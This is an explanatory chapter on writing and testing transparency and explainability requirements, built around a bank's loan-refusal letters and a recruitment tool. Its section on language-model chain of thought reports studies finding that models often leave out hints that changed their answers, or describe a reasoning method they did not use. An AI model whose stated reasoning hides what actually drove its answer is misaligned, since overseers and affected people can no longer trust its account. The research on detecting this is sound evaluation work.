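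The need for explanation also varies with the behaviour. Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang (2021), in *Cases for Explainable Software Systems*, studied smart-home situations that could puzzle residents. In one, Bob switches on the dishwasher at 7 pm and nothing happens, because he once set a rule to save electricity at peak times. Sadeghi and colleagues propose that the need for an explanation grows with the complexity of the behaviour and the cost of the action, and shrinks the more often the behaviour occurs. Advice to lower the temperature in a greenhouse full of seedlings needs explaining more than a film recommendation does. These factors are plausible, but the researchers derived them from examples and set no thresholds.

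A loan refusal harms the applicant, is hard to understand and happens rarely in any one person's life. All three factors favour giving an explanation without waiting for a request. Approved applicants have much less reason to read one, so the bank could leave the reasons out of its 14,000 approval letters a year and provide them on request, which costs little once the letter program exists. A loan officer who sees 80 applications a day could open the reasons when needed, and the system could show them automatically only for unusual cases.

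Explanations can also harm the system and its owner. Chazette and colleagues compiled a catalogue of 57 qualities that explainability can affect. The negative effects it lists include higher development costs and weaker protection of trade secrets. Explanations can help or harm privacy and security, since they may show users how a system protects them or show attackers how to get around that protection. They can also reduce safety by distracting someone at a critical moment, which is a reason to let a driver read about a detour after parking. The catalogue gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it can help a team raise questions but is less useful for settling them.

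Such drawbacks often justify narrowing an explanation rather than omitting it. If applicants could exploit the exact number of points for each entry, the letter can name the entries and omit the points. Where the law gives the applicant a right to an explanation, the bank can't drop the requirement to save money.

The hardest case is a decision that nobody can explain truthfully, for example because it depends on an outside rating whose basis the bank has never seen. If the specification still demands a reason in every letter, the developers may well invent a plausible one. The bank would do better to obtain the missing data, use a model it can explain, or stop using the rating for refusals. If it decides that it owes no explanation and that none is worth providing, it should record the decision and the grounds for it next to its other requirements. Those grounds can stop applying when the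 system changes. For example, officers can read the reasons for a decision off a formula with five weights, but they can no longer do so once the bank replaces the formula with a larger model.

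## Testing whether explanations are accurate and understood

Once the bank has written its explainability requirements, the auditor has to check whether the refusal letters meet them. The bank needs separate tests for accuracy and understanding, because an explanation can pass one and fail the other. A printout of every weight in the model would be perfectly faithful, meaning that it matches what determined the score, but no applicant could understand it. "Your savings are too low" is easy to understand, but it is a false explanation if the model did not use savings.

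### What an accurate explanation has to match

An accurate letter has to give a rationale, meaning causes that affected the decision. A justification alone is not enough, because it gives sufficient grounds for the decision whatever the causes were. ISO/IEC also count the absence of a factor, an interaction between two factors, and a step missing from the decision process as causes. The rationale for a refusal could therefore be that the applicant's file contained no repayment history.

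Justifications and rationales need different checks. An experienced lender can confirm a justification such as "your debts are too high for this loan" by reading the file, without seeing the model. To confirm it as a rationale, somebody has to change the debts in the file, run the model again and see whether the score changes. An auditor without access to the model or its records can therefore only check justifications.

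### How the main kinds of explanation are made

| Kind | How developers produce it | Example for a refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | A program estimates how much each input raised or lowered the score, for instance by replacing it with a typical value | "Three missed payments lowered your score by 80 points." |
| Counterfactual | A program searches for a small change to the inputs that would reverse the decision | "Without the three missed payments, we would have approved your loan." |
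| Interpretable model | The developers use a model simple enough to read, such as a formula with five weights | "Each missed payment costs 25 points." |
| Text written by a model | A language model writes reasons in prose along with its answer | "Your recent repayment record suggests a high risk." |

Contributions and counterfactuals are usually post hoc explanations, which developers make by analysing a model after training. An interpretable model's formula is the decision process, so the main risk is that people misread it. Explanations written by a language model are the hardest to check, because the model can write a fluent reason that had no effect on its answer.

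The inputs can also cause confusion. ISO/IEC point out that a model's features may differ from what a user typed in, because the system may process the entries first. For example, an applicant enters an income and a list of debts, but the model may use only the ratio of debt to income.

### Measuring accuracy

ISO/IEC define behavioural accuracy as how well the outcomes to which an explanation leads match the decisions that the system actually makes. The simplest way to put a number on it is a share:

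> behavioural accuracy = cases where the explanation leads to the system's actual decision ÷ all cases tested

Suppose the bank tells the auditor that its model refuses people whose debts exceed 40% of their income. The auditor applies this rule to last year's 20,000 applications, and it matches the model's decision in 18,400 of them, or 92%. A rule that approved everybody would match 70% of the decisions without explaining any of them, so the auditor also checks approvals and refusals separately. The bank's rule matches 13,600 of the 14,000 approvals, but only 4,800 of the 6,000 refusals, or 80%.

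Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the model uses debts. People with heavy debts also tend to miss payments, and the model may use only the missed payments. The rule would then be a good justification for most refusals without being the model's rationale for any of them.

A removal test gets closer to the causes. The tester replaces the inputs that the explanation names with typical values and runs the model again. If f(x) is the score for application x:

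> removal effect = f(x with the named inputs replaced) − f(x)

For the applicant with three missed payments, the difference is 620 − 540 = 80 points. The tester should also replace randomly chosen inputs, the same number each time. If that raises the score by 75 points on average, the inputs named in the explanation affect the score only slightly more than random ones.

Removal tests mislead when inputs overlap or interact. If the model uses both "missed payments" and "days in arrears", replacing one may leave the score low because the other carries the same information, and missed payments will seem not to matter. The test overstates effects if the model deducts 60 points only when an applicant has both a new job and a large existing loan. Replacing either one restores all 60 points, so the two effects add up to 120 points although the applicant lost only 60. Replacement can also create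 impossible applicants, such as one with no missed payments and 90 days in arrears. The training data included no one like that, so the model's score for them may mean little. The tester can replace related inputs together, but then can't tell which of them mattered.

In a perturbation test, the tester changes inputs by a chosen amount and compares the change in score that the explanation predicts with the one that occurs:

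> perturbation error = average of |predicted change − actual change|

Suppose a letter to someone with three missed payments implies that each one lowers their score by about 27 points. Removing one should then raise the score by about 27. If the model lowers the score only when there are three missed payments, removing one raises it by 80, an error of 53 points. Testers who make only tiny changes can miss jumps like this, so they should choose changes of a size that matters to the recipient.

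A counterfactual letter allows an especially simple perturbation test, which is to make the stated change and see whether the decision reverses:

> reversal rate = refusals that the stated change turns into approvals ÷ refusals tested

A letter program can score well on this test by exaggerating. If it tells applicants to double their income, following that advice would reverse nearly every refusal, even where a 5% raise would be enough. The auditor should also try half of the stated change and count how often that would have been enough. A reversal also doesn't identify the original cause of the refusal, since a higher income might make up for somebody else's missed payments wrongly recorded in the applicant's file. For applicants who want to contest a refusal, it is better to test the ranking of the most damaging entries.

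*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), written when the AI Act was still a proposal, argues that a metric for legal compliance should work with every kind of model the law covers and adapt to the goals of different recipients. It should also be accessible, give reproducible results, and measure how far explanations help people assess risks to their rights. If the bank keeps its old model versions, the reversal rate does well on model coverage and on accessibility and reproducibility. It does less well on rights, because a model that discriminates by district can still produce counterfactuals that work every time.

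### Measuring understanding

ISO/IEC define simulatability as people's ability to process the information they receive and apply the criteria in their heads to obtain the output. A tester can measure it by giving people an explanation and some new applications, and asking what the model will decide:

> simulatability score = decisions predicted correctly ÷ decisions predicted

Someone who always guesses "approved" would be right 70% of the time on the bank's ordinary applications. The tester should therefore use equal numbers of approvals and refusals, and compare the results with those of a group that saw no explanation. Simulatability suits developers and loan officers, who need to anticipate the model, but it is a poor measure for applicants, who only need to understand the decision on their own application. It also doesn't guarantee good judgement. In the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh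 and colleagues, the people who best predicted the apartment-price model weren't better at correcting its mistakes.

In a comprehension test, people answer questions about a case they have been shown. *In Terms of Explainability* ties understanding to a person's abilities, which range from recognising content to designing something with it. The question determines which ability is tested. An applicant who has received a bank's refusal letter can answer "Which entry does the letter mention?" by copying a line. "One of these payments was not yours. What would you send the bank, and what would you ask it to do?" requires the applicant to use the letter, which is closer to what contesting a refusal involves.

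Asking people whether they understood the letter is not a substitute for testing their understanding. In the hiring experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding but did not help them catch wrong scores.

### The bank's test results

Each of the bank's letters names a change that should have led to approval. To test accuracy, the auditor draws 500 letters at random, makes the stated change in each file and reruns the stored model. To test understanding, the auditor asks 60 volunteers without financial training to each read a letter and answer a question about it. All figures are invented.

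| | Accuracy | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 440 of 500 refusals reversed (88%) | 45 of 60 people correct (75%) |
| Required | 95% | 70% |
| 95% Wilson interval | 85% to 91% | 63% to 84% |
| Verdict | Not met | Not established |

A sample gives only an estimate of the rate among all letters or all applicants. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true rates are compatible with the result. With p for the observed share, n for the sample size and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

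> [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The accuracy result is clear, because the whole interval is below 95%. The auditor then examines the 60 letters that failed and finds that 45 advised spreading the loan over five years instead of three. The letter program had tested this advice by lowering the monthly instalment without changing the term, but the model gives longer terms a lower score. In the other 15, the program had rounded the amount of debt to repay down to the nearest hundred, which left the applicant just short of 600 points. The developers can fix both faults, but they then need a new random sample, because the old letters would show only that the program now handles the cases it was repaired for.

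The comprehension result of 75% is above the required 70%, but the true rate could be as low as 63%, so the bank has neither met the requirement nor clearly missed it. With 60 volunteers, 49 would have had to answer correctly to establish a rate of at least 70%. If the share of correct answers stays at 75%, the bank needs about 324 volunteers to establish this.

The bank would have passed if the requirement had been "at least 42 of 60 volunteers answer correctly". That wording is easier to apply, but the result depends more on chance, and refused applicants bear the consequences if the bank passes because of a lucky sample. Stakeholders should choose between the two wordings before the test, when nobody knows which one favours the bank.

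The result also depends on the form of the question. If it offered four options and everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, about 40 people knew it and 5 of the other 20 guessed correctly. That would mean 67% understood the letter, which is below the requirement even before allowing for sampling error.

Together, the two results show that the worst-off applicants are those who get false advice and understand it. At an error rate of 12%, about 720 of the 6,000 applicants refused each year get a letter with false advice. If they understand their letters as often as everyone else, 540 of them will understand the false advice, and some will spend months following it for nothing. Making the letters clearer before making them accurate would increase the number of applicants who understand false advice.

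### Principles and levels that go beyond the two tests

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published by NIST in 2021, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues give a wider list of things to check:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanations.
- **Explanation accuracy:** an explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
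- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

The bank meets the first principle just by sending letters, since that principle sets no standard for their quality. The comprehension test covers the second principle, and the reversal test covers the third. NIST distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. It also notes that a more detailed explanation may be more accurate but less meaningful to some audiences.

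Neither of the bank's tests covers knowledge limits. The model was built for personal loans, so the auditor could add 50 business loan applications to the others and check that the system passes every one to a loan officer without scoring it. If the system did score them, the letters could accurately explain scores that it should not have produced.

*A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems* (Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, 2023) proposes increasing levels of explainability for whole systems and a metric for how explainable a system is at a given level. Reports should therefore state the level with any score from this metric, just as they should state the stakeholder group with any grade under IEEE 7001.

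*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the levels of autonomy. At level 1, people can access an explanation while the system runs. At level 2, the system recognises behaviour that needs explaining and explains it without being asked. At level 4, it can also optimise its explanations or hold a dialogue about them. The bank's letter program appears to be capable of level 2, because it sends reasons with every refusal, but 12% of its letters give false advice. Levels like these help a team plan what to build, but the team still has to test the explanations the system produces.

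### Do language models state what influenced their answers?

The bank could also let a language model read each application, decide, and write the letter. Many current language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps look like an explanation, and some researchers use them as one. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, a central method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's real reasoning. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

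Barez and colleagues set four conditions for relying on stated reasoning. Each step must matter to the answer, so that replacing it with its opposite would make a difference. The answer must depend on the steps and not on something else. The steps must include every critical cause of the answer, and they must be sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law.

Researchers usually test whether an explanation omits a cause by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint.

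Anthropic used this design in 2025 on two models trained to reason at length. The written reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed the model's answers about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning could not have known that a hint was involved.

Newer models vary far more in how often they acknowledge hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged it in its reasoning 39.7% of the time, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%, the highest. The rate also depended on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged hints based on their own earlier answers 35.5% of the time, and hints based on the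 user's opinion 53.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

These rates concern the reasoning text, which an applicant would not normally see. Using a simple keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) finds that only one of the two texts acknowledges the hint in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model with the best reasoning text, the figure is 92.5%. A bank that tested only this model's reasoning could conclude that its explanations were faithful, even if almost every letter to applicants left out the decisive influence.

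### How much do the rates depend on the test?

In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three methods of detecting acknowledgements to the same 10,276 reasoning texts. The acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and for hints based on the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A requirement such as "the reasoning mentions the influence in 90% of cases" therefore has to specify who or what counts the mentions.

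Where the influence comes from also changes the result. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. The models answered questions people disagree on, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt revealed the user's leaning, either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returned. Some prompts summarised the leaning, and others contained only raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

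The researchers counted only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the cue. They then asked how often the answer followed the user's leaning, and how often the reasoning stated a decision to adapt to it. Merely mentioning the leaning wasn't enough. From these two rates they calculated how often the influence went unstated:

> unstated influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

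Depending on the condition, 43% to 58% of answers followed the cue. All 15 models stated the decision in their reasoning less often when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the leaning. Unstated influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools. An instruction to attribute all information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models but widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unstated influence from the user's message rose. With a second model as judge, rates of stated decisions were higher for every model, but the main findings held.

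A loan application resembles the tool condition, because the model would read payslips, account statements and officers' notes and have to infer most of what matters. Tests that put a hint in the question could therefore make a model's reasoning look more complete than it would be at the bank. Outsiders also can't run the full test on many of the newest closed models, because their developers release only a summary of the reasoning.

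### Is an omission the same as a false explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests mistake incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. A language model carries out many computations in parallel, so any short account must leave most of them out. Other measures rated many of the chains of thought that failed a hint test as faithful, including more than half of them in some models. Zaman and Srivastava also found that models mentioned hints in their reasoning much more often when they had more compute for answering.

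Leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of a chain of thought false. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, and they don't expect a chain of thought to describe every computation. But whether an omission is harmless depends on what the explanation is for. Applicants can't contest a factor that a refusal letter leaves out, so a letter meant to help them contest the decision must include all the most important factors, whatever the bank calls an omission.

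Some omissions make an explanation false. Barez and colleagues cite a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computations as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate with something like a lookup table, but when asked for its method, it gave the one taught in school, which involves carrying digits. The answer was correct and the explanation was clear, so nobody could have found the discrepancy by reading the text.

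Researchers can also change the reasoning itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes earlier tests that remove steps to see whether the answer depends on them, and adds a test that inserts an error to see whether the model follows it. If the answer stays the same after either change, the steps probably didn't produce it. These tests can mislead too, because a model may correct the planted error without writing the correction down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important steps appear with how much they affect the answer. It also cites evidence that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't solve the task without it, and that models sometimes keep writing long after their answer is settled. A simple loan decision may not require any written reasoning, which is a reason to be more suspicious of the reasoning a model gives for it.

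Before it lets a language model decide, the bank could plant a hint of its own. Suppose the auditor takes 200 applications that the model approved and adds a note to each: "The branch manager would rather not have this customer." The model now refuses 40 of them, and 10 of the 40 letters mention the note. The letters therefore disclose the influence in 25% of the changed decisions and omit it for 30 of the 200 applicants, or 15%. The auditor should also rerun the 200 original files without the note. If the model refuses 8 of them, some of the 40 changes were probably random.

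It would be safer to keep the scoring model for the decision and use the language model only to put the letter program's findings into plain words. The auditor could then compare each sentence of a letter with a repeatable calculation.

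## Why the two are hard to separate in practice

Every reason the bank gives in its refusal letters also provides information about the system. Work on explainability can therefore keep changing transparency, and vice versa, even when an engineer writes separate requirements for them.

### An explanation is itself a disclosure

Chazette and colleagues link explainability to disclosing information, because explaining is one way to disclose it. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* defines explainability as the "potential of information to be used for explaining". By that definition, the bank's list of 40 features has some explainability as long as a loan officer could use it to explain a score, even if none ever does.

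Disclosures can also serve the same purpose as explanations. ISO/IEC note that explainability methods don't have to produce explanations and can instead help people understand the reasons for themselves. For example, people can use a published scoring formula with five weights to work out why a system gave a particular score.

This overlap causes trouble when a reason reveals something the bank meant to withhold. Suppose the bank keeps its formula secret so that applicants can't game it, but sends each refused applicant their five inputs and their score. The score is a constant plus five weighted inputs, so the formula has six unknowns. Six applicants with sufficiently different files can pool their letters, solve six equations and recover the formula. The letters would meet the explainability requirement but reveal what the transparency requirement says to keep secret, so whoever writes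 one requirement has to read the other.

### Both depend on the addressee

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) gives the example of an object falling from a table. Nothing about the event is hidden, but how well an observer understands it depends on how much physics they know. Similarly, a page on the model's error rates may inform an auditor but mean nothing to an applicant.

Once a standard requires information to be "communicated" and not merely available, testers must account for the difference between these two readers. To find out whether a bank has communicated its error rates to applicants, a tester has to ask applicants what the page told them, which is already a small test of understanding. The two qualities still differ in what people must understand. For transparency, an applicant should be able to repeat the fact that the bank disclosed, such as "a model scores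 my application", whereas for explainability the applicant has to know why the system produced its result.

Some authors define transparency in terms of understanding. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, calls a model transparent if people can understand it on its own, which is close to what other authors call interpretable.

### Access can be a precondition

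"Black box" has two meanings, and ISO/IEC give each its own name. With a closed box, a program can obtain only the outputs, and access to the rest of the model removes that limit. An opaque box is a model that people can't understand by reading it, even if they have all of it.

Explanation methods differ in how much access to the model they need. *Interpretability is not Explainability* (2023) calls transparency the "cornerstone of explainability", because one has to know how opaque a model is before deciding how to explain it. The bank's letter program replaces one input at a time and reruns the model, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals. Methods that trace a score through the model's weights need access to those weights, and a developer who wants to know which training records caused a pattern also needs the records.

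Suppose the bank replaces its model with one that a vendor runs as an online service. The letter program can still work, but testing 40 features for each of 6,000 refusals takes 240,000 extra queries a year, which would cost 12,000 euros at a hypothetical price of 5 cents per query. The developers can no longer search for faulty training records, because the vendor has them. The bank therefore has to negotiate access to the records before it buys the model.

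An explanation can also depend on a single fact, such as whether a person or software scored an interview. The recruitment tool that Brännström and colleagues examined interviews candidates by chat and scores their answers. Software scores most candidates, one answer at a time. Human evaluators score the rest, and earlier answers can affect how they judge later ones. The tool didn't show which candidates had a human evaluator. The researchers imagine a candidate who gives hostile answers to two questions, then competent answers to the next sixteen, and gets low scores for all of them. A human evaluator's irritation might explain the scores, but if software gave them, a fault would be more likely because it judges each answer separately. The person handling the candidate's appeal could see every answer and score and still not be able to tell whether irritation or a fault was the cause.

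### One page, one team and one paragraph of guidance

The same letter often has to provide both transparency and explainability. It might state that the bank used a model, list the data, give the reasons and tell the applicant how to complain. The few people who know the model are likely to write the letter, and they see it as one task. In their 2023 article, Balasubramaniam and colleagues recommend that people from several disciplines define explainability requirements together. At the bank, a lawyer could then notice a missing disclosure and a loan officer an unclear reason.

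Guidelines encourage teams to merge transparency and explainability. *A Scoping Review of Transparency and Explainability in AI Ethics Guidelines* (Hooper and Lunn, 2024) compared documents from ten countries that lead in AI. The passages on the two qualities ranged from 73 to 601 words, and half had 122 or fewer, which leaves little room to separate them. Israel's policy describes explainability as the ability either to explain how a system operates or to give the reasons for a particular decision, so a general description of the model would count as explainability.

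Companies also combine the two terms in a single sentence. Balasubramaniam and colleagues report that one guideline in the Finnish sample includes the instruction to "develop explainable AI that is transparent across processes and functions".

### How the two pull apart

Merging transparency and explainability can do harm because more disclosure can reduce understanding, as the experiments on visible model weights suggest. Suppose 45 of 60 volunteers understand a bank's refusal letter that gives three reasons. The legal department then adds the other 37 features to the same page, and only 33 of 60 new volunteers understand it. The bank could put the reasons on the first page and the full list in an attachment, then repeat the test.

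A simple explanation can also hide how the system works. Suppose the model penalises missed payments only if the applicant has been in their job for less than two years. A letter that says "Three missed payments lowered your score by 80 points" is accurate for an applicant who started a job last year. But an auditor who read only the letters would conclude that the model treats all missed payments alike, and might never ask why it is harder on people who change jobs.

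The recruitment tool has a similar problem because it interviews candidates by chat. Candidates naturally assume that one assessor is following the conversation, as Brännström and colleagues point out, when the tool collects the answers first and usually scores each one separately. The familiar format makes the interview easy to follow but misleads candidates about how the tool scores them.

### What else explainability helps or harms

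Explanations affect many other qualities besides transparency. To map these effects, Chazette and colleagues built their 2021 catalogue of 57 qualities. They found 104 papers by searching selected sources by hand and another 125 by following references backwards and forwards. They agreed closely on which papers to include, with kappa values of 0.81 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They then coded the passages that discussed other qualities and looked for claimed benefits and harms.

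Seven people at a workshop, mostly academics in requirements engineering, checked the result. Before the workshop, they received sketches of systems and the list of qualities, without the directions of the effects, and judged the effects for themselves. The table combines their judgements with those from the literature.

| Effect of explainability | Number of qualities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only helps | 36 | Transparency, fairness, accountability, auditability, debugging |
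| Can help or harm | 14 | Understandability, usability, privacy, security, safety, accuracy |
| Only harms | 7 | Trade secrets, development cost, efficiency, adaptability |

The catalogue counts kinds of effect, so a slight gain in customer loyalty counts as much as a large increase in cost. The ratio of 36 to 7 therefore doesn't show that the benefits of explainability outweigh its drawbacks. The catalogue also records what authors claimed, whether or not they had measured it, and the search ended in March 2020, before today's language models.

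The literature reported both benefits and harms for privacy and security, while the engineers initially named only harms. For accuracy, the literature again reported both, but the engineers named only a benefit. In the discussion, they could relate to all the benefits and harms found in the literature, so a team that relies on its own experience may overlook effects that it would recognise once pointed out.

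### Privacy, security, trade secrets and cost

Explanations can protect privacy by showing developers that the model uses an input closely related to something sensitive, so that they can remove that input. But explanations can also expose personal data. If a couple applies for a loan together and the bank sends both of them a letter citing "three missed payments on a credit card", one of them may learn about a card the other had kept secret. The bank could instead send each applicant only the reasons that come from their own file, and tell them that the other applicant's file also affected the decision.

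Explanations can help attackers too. If a bank's refusal letter says "we received four applications from your device this week", a fraudster learns to use another device. The bank might withhold this reason from the applicant and give it to the auditor. For automated refusals, a bank subject to the GDPR can't decide alone to withhold the reason, because a court or supervisory authority may have to weigh the competing interests.

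Trade secrets appear in the catalogue only as a harm, but the bank can estimate how much its letters reveal. It could give a developer 1,000 letters and measure how well the developer can use them to predict other applicants' scores.

Explanations also cost money to build and maintain. Chazette and colleagues give the example of financial software whose explanation module must be updated when lending rules change. Israel's policy, as quoted by Hooper and Lunn, warns that broad explainability requirements could be technically complex and expensive, and could inhibit innovation. This is a good argument against requiring explanations for every output, but a weak one against explaining loan refusals, which are few and matter a lot to the applicant.

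Running time is easier to deal with. If one run of the model takes 10 milliseconds, testing 40 features takes 0.4 seconds, which might be too slow for approving a card payment at a till. The delay does not matter if the explanation goes out in a letter the next day, so the bank can avoid the conflict by computing the explanation after the decision.

### Must interpretable models be less accurate?

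The catalogue lists a trade-off between explainability and accuracy because a model simple enough for people to read may lose some predictive power. A formula with five weights, for example, can't represent every pattern that a model with millions of weights can. This trade-off applies only to interpretable models. A post hoc explanation leaves the model and its accuracy unchanged, but it may not accurately reflect how the model works.

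In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models are necessarily less interpretable. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. An interpretable model also helps developers find faults in the data, which can make the next version more accurate. The catalogue includes a similar benefit, which is that developers can use explanations to improve a model.

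These positions conflict less than they seem to. A simple model may have to be less accurate, but not necessarily on every task. Rudin's argument applies well to loan scoring, where the inputs are facts such as income and missed payments. It is much weaker for photographs or free text, where individual pixels or letters mean little.

The bank can settle the question for its own data by testing both models on loans that neither has seen. Suppose it takes 2,000 such loans, half of which defaulted. The large model classifies 1,500 correctly (75%) and the formula 1,470 (73.5%). They disagree on 200 loans, of which the large model gets 115 right and the formula 85. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly:

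> (115 − 85) ± 1.96 × √200 = 30 ± 28 loans

The large model is probably more accurate, but its advantage could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points. The bank has to decide whether that advantage justifies the separate letter program the large model requires, which has its own faults. The developers could read the reasons directly from the formula.

### Transparency as answerability

Brännström and colleagues propose to stop sorting demands into transparency and explainability and to ask only whether the system can answer people's questions. They describe each role by the questions people in it legitimately need answered, what those people know about how the process works, and what they can read in the records of particular cases. Legitimate questions come from a role's rights, obligations and practical responsibilities. For example, a recruiter who has to treat candidates equally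 needs to know whether they were treated equally.

One approach represents the process as a network of information and the steps that transform it. The network settles a question if it is compatible with only one answer. For example, it settles whether the recruitment tool uses CVs in its scoring. The tool doesn't, because no path leads from the CV to the score. The network doesn't settle whether the scoring was automatic, because it contains three automatic routes and one through a human evaluator. A system is transparent to people in a given role if what they know and can access settles all their questions.

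The municipality had not yet introduced the tool, so the researchers modelled three ways of doing so. They based the models on documents and more than ten hours of interviews. The table shows how they rated three of the 24 questions.

| Question | Before the tool | Tool only screens for basic requirements | Tool's scores replace the staff's first scoring | Tool's ranking decides who is interviewed |
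|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Answerable | Answerable | Partly | Blocked for those ranked too low, partly for the others |
| Hiring manager: can I justify this candidate over the others? | Answerable | Answerable | Partly | Partly, for those who reach an interview |
| Appeals assessor: do the records show that staff followed the procedure? | Blocked | Blocked | Partly | Partly |

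The tool is the same in every column, so the differences come from how the municipality would use it. Recruiters get fewer answers when they no longer score candidates themselves. The appeals assessor gets more, because staff had kept few records of their meetings. After the assessment, the municipality began logging informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates had a human evaluator. Each change helped several roles. This is a single case, the researchers assigned the ratings themselves, and Brännström co-owns the firm that was paid to assess the tool.

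For the question of truth, the proposal puts "Which data did you use?" and "Why did you refuse me?" through the same check, so nobody has to agree on a label for either before finding out whether the bank has an answer. The check would also expose the bank's reliance on an outside credit rating whose basis it has never seen.

The formal definition of transparency doesn't require understanding, but "effective transparency" would. Suppose the bank sends an applicant all three million weights, the inputs and a program that calculates the score. The bank is then transparent to the applicant by the formal definition, because they have everything needed to settle whether the missed payments caused the refusal. But an applicant who can't use the program still won't know whether they did. Brännström and colleagues leave this problem to future work on effective transparency, under which an answer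 would have to let people act or judge as their role requires. They also argue that answers tied to a role's own responsibilities are easier to understand. That may hold for recruiters, who deal with candidates every day, but a refused applicant may be reading about credit scoring for the first time.

The proposal doesn't decide which questions are legitimate either, so if the auditor wants the training data and the bank refuses, they will now argue about that. Answerability therefore works well as a first check on whether the bank has true answers, but the bank still needs to test whether people understand them.

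### Splitting a compound requirement

A requirement that mixes the two qualities can be split in six steps:

1. Rewrite it as the questions that each addressee would ask.
2. Check that the system's records hold a true answer to each question. If they don't, start keeping the records or remove the question and note why.
3. Sort the questions by asking whether information alone would satisfy the person, or whether they need reasons.
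4. Write a disclosure requirement and an explanation requirement, each with its own acceptance criterion.
5. Check both for conflicts with privacy, security, trade secrets and cost, and check that neither reveals what the other withholds.
6. Record the link between them: which terms and facts they share, who updates them, and how to test that they agree.

Suppose the bank's specification says: "Applicants shall receive a clear and transparent account of how the model affects their application." Asked what this means, the stakeholders come up with two questions. Applicants should be able to find out which data the model uses and where the bank gets them, and refused applicants should also learn which entries counted against them. The stored inputs and model version hold the answers, except where an officer overruled the model, so the bank excludes those cases and covers them separately. The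 invented result is:

| | Requirement | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Every applicant receives a list of the model's 40 features, in six groups, with the source of each group | The auditor finds every input of the current model on the list. Of 100 applicants, at least 80 know that some data come from a credit agency. |
| Explanation | Every refusal letter names the three entries that lowered the score most, with what the bank has on file for each | The bank's existing criterion for applicants, with 300 sampled letters and volunteers who look for planted errors |
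| Link | Each entry in a letter has the same name and source as on the list. Both documents show the model version, and the head of lending approves a new version only when both match it. | All entries in the 300 letters appear on the list for that version. Of 50 volunteers with both documents and an error that came from the agency, at least 40 say that they would ask the agency to correct it. |

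Checking the link catches faults that separate tests can miss. Suppose the auditor finds the list complete in January. In March the developers replace "time at current address" with "time in current job" and update the letter program but not the list. The letters pass their test in April. A refused applicant then reads that a short time in the job counted against them, but finds no mention of employment on the list. Each document passed its most recent test, but the applicant now has reason to suspect that the bank uses data it hasn't disclosed. The first such letter would fail the link's criterion.

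### When splitting isn't worth it

Splitting transparency and explainability into separate requirements gives the bank more to write, test and maintain, so it isn't worth doing if one test would check both. Suppose the bank switches to the five-weight formula and prints it on a card for its loan officers. A tester can hand an officer the card and an application, and ask for the score and the entry that lowered it most. An officer who gets both right has received the information and understood the reasons.

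Low stakes are another good reason not to split transparency and explainability into separate requirements. If software sorts the bank's incoming mail and sends a letter to the wrong department, the mistake delays the letter by a day, and a note telling staff that the sorting is automatic is probably enough. The same goes for an early prototype that only its developers use and may discard next month.

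In doubtful cases, the engineer can ask whether the system could plausibly meet one half of the requirement and fail the other, and whether the bank would act differently if it did. If either answer is no, a single requirement is enough. The engineer should still record the assumption behind that decision, such as the bank's use of the card with five weights, because the requirement will need splitting if the bank goes back to a model its officers can't read.
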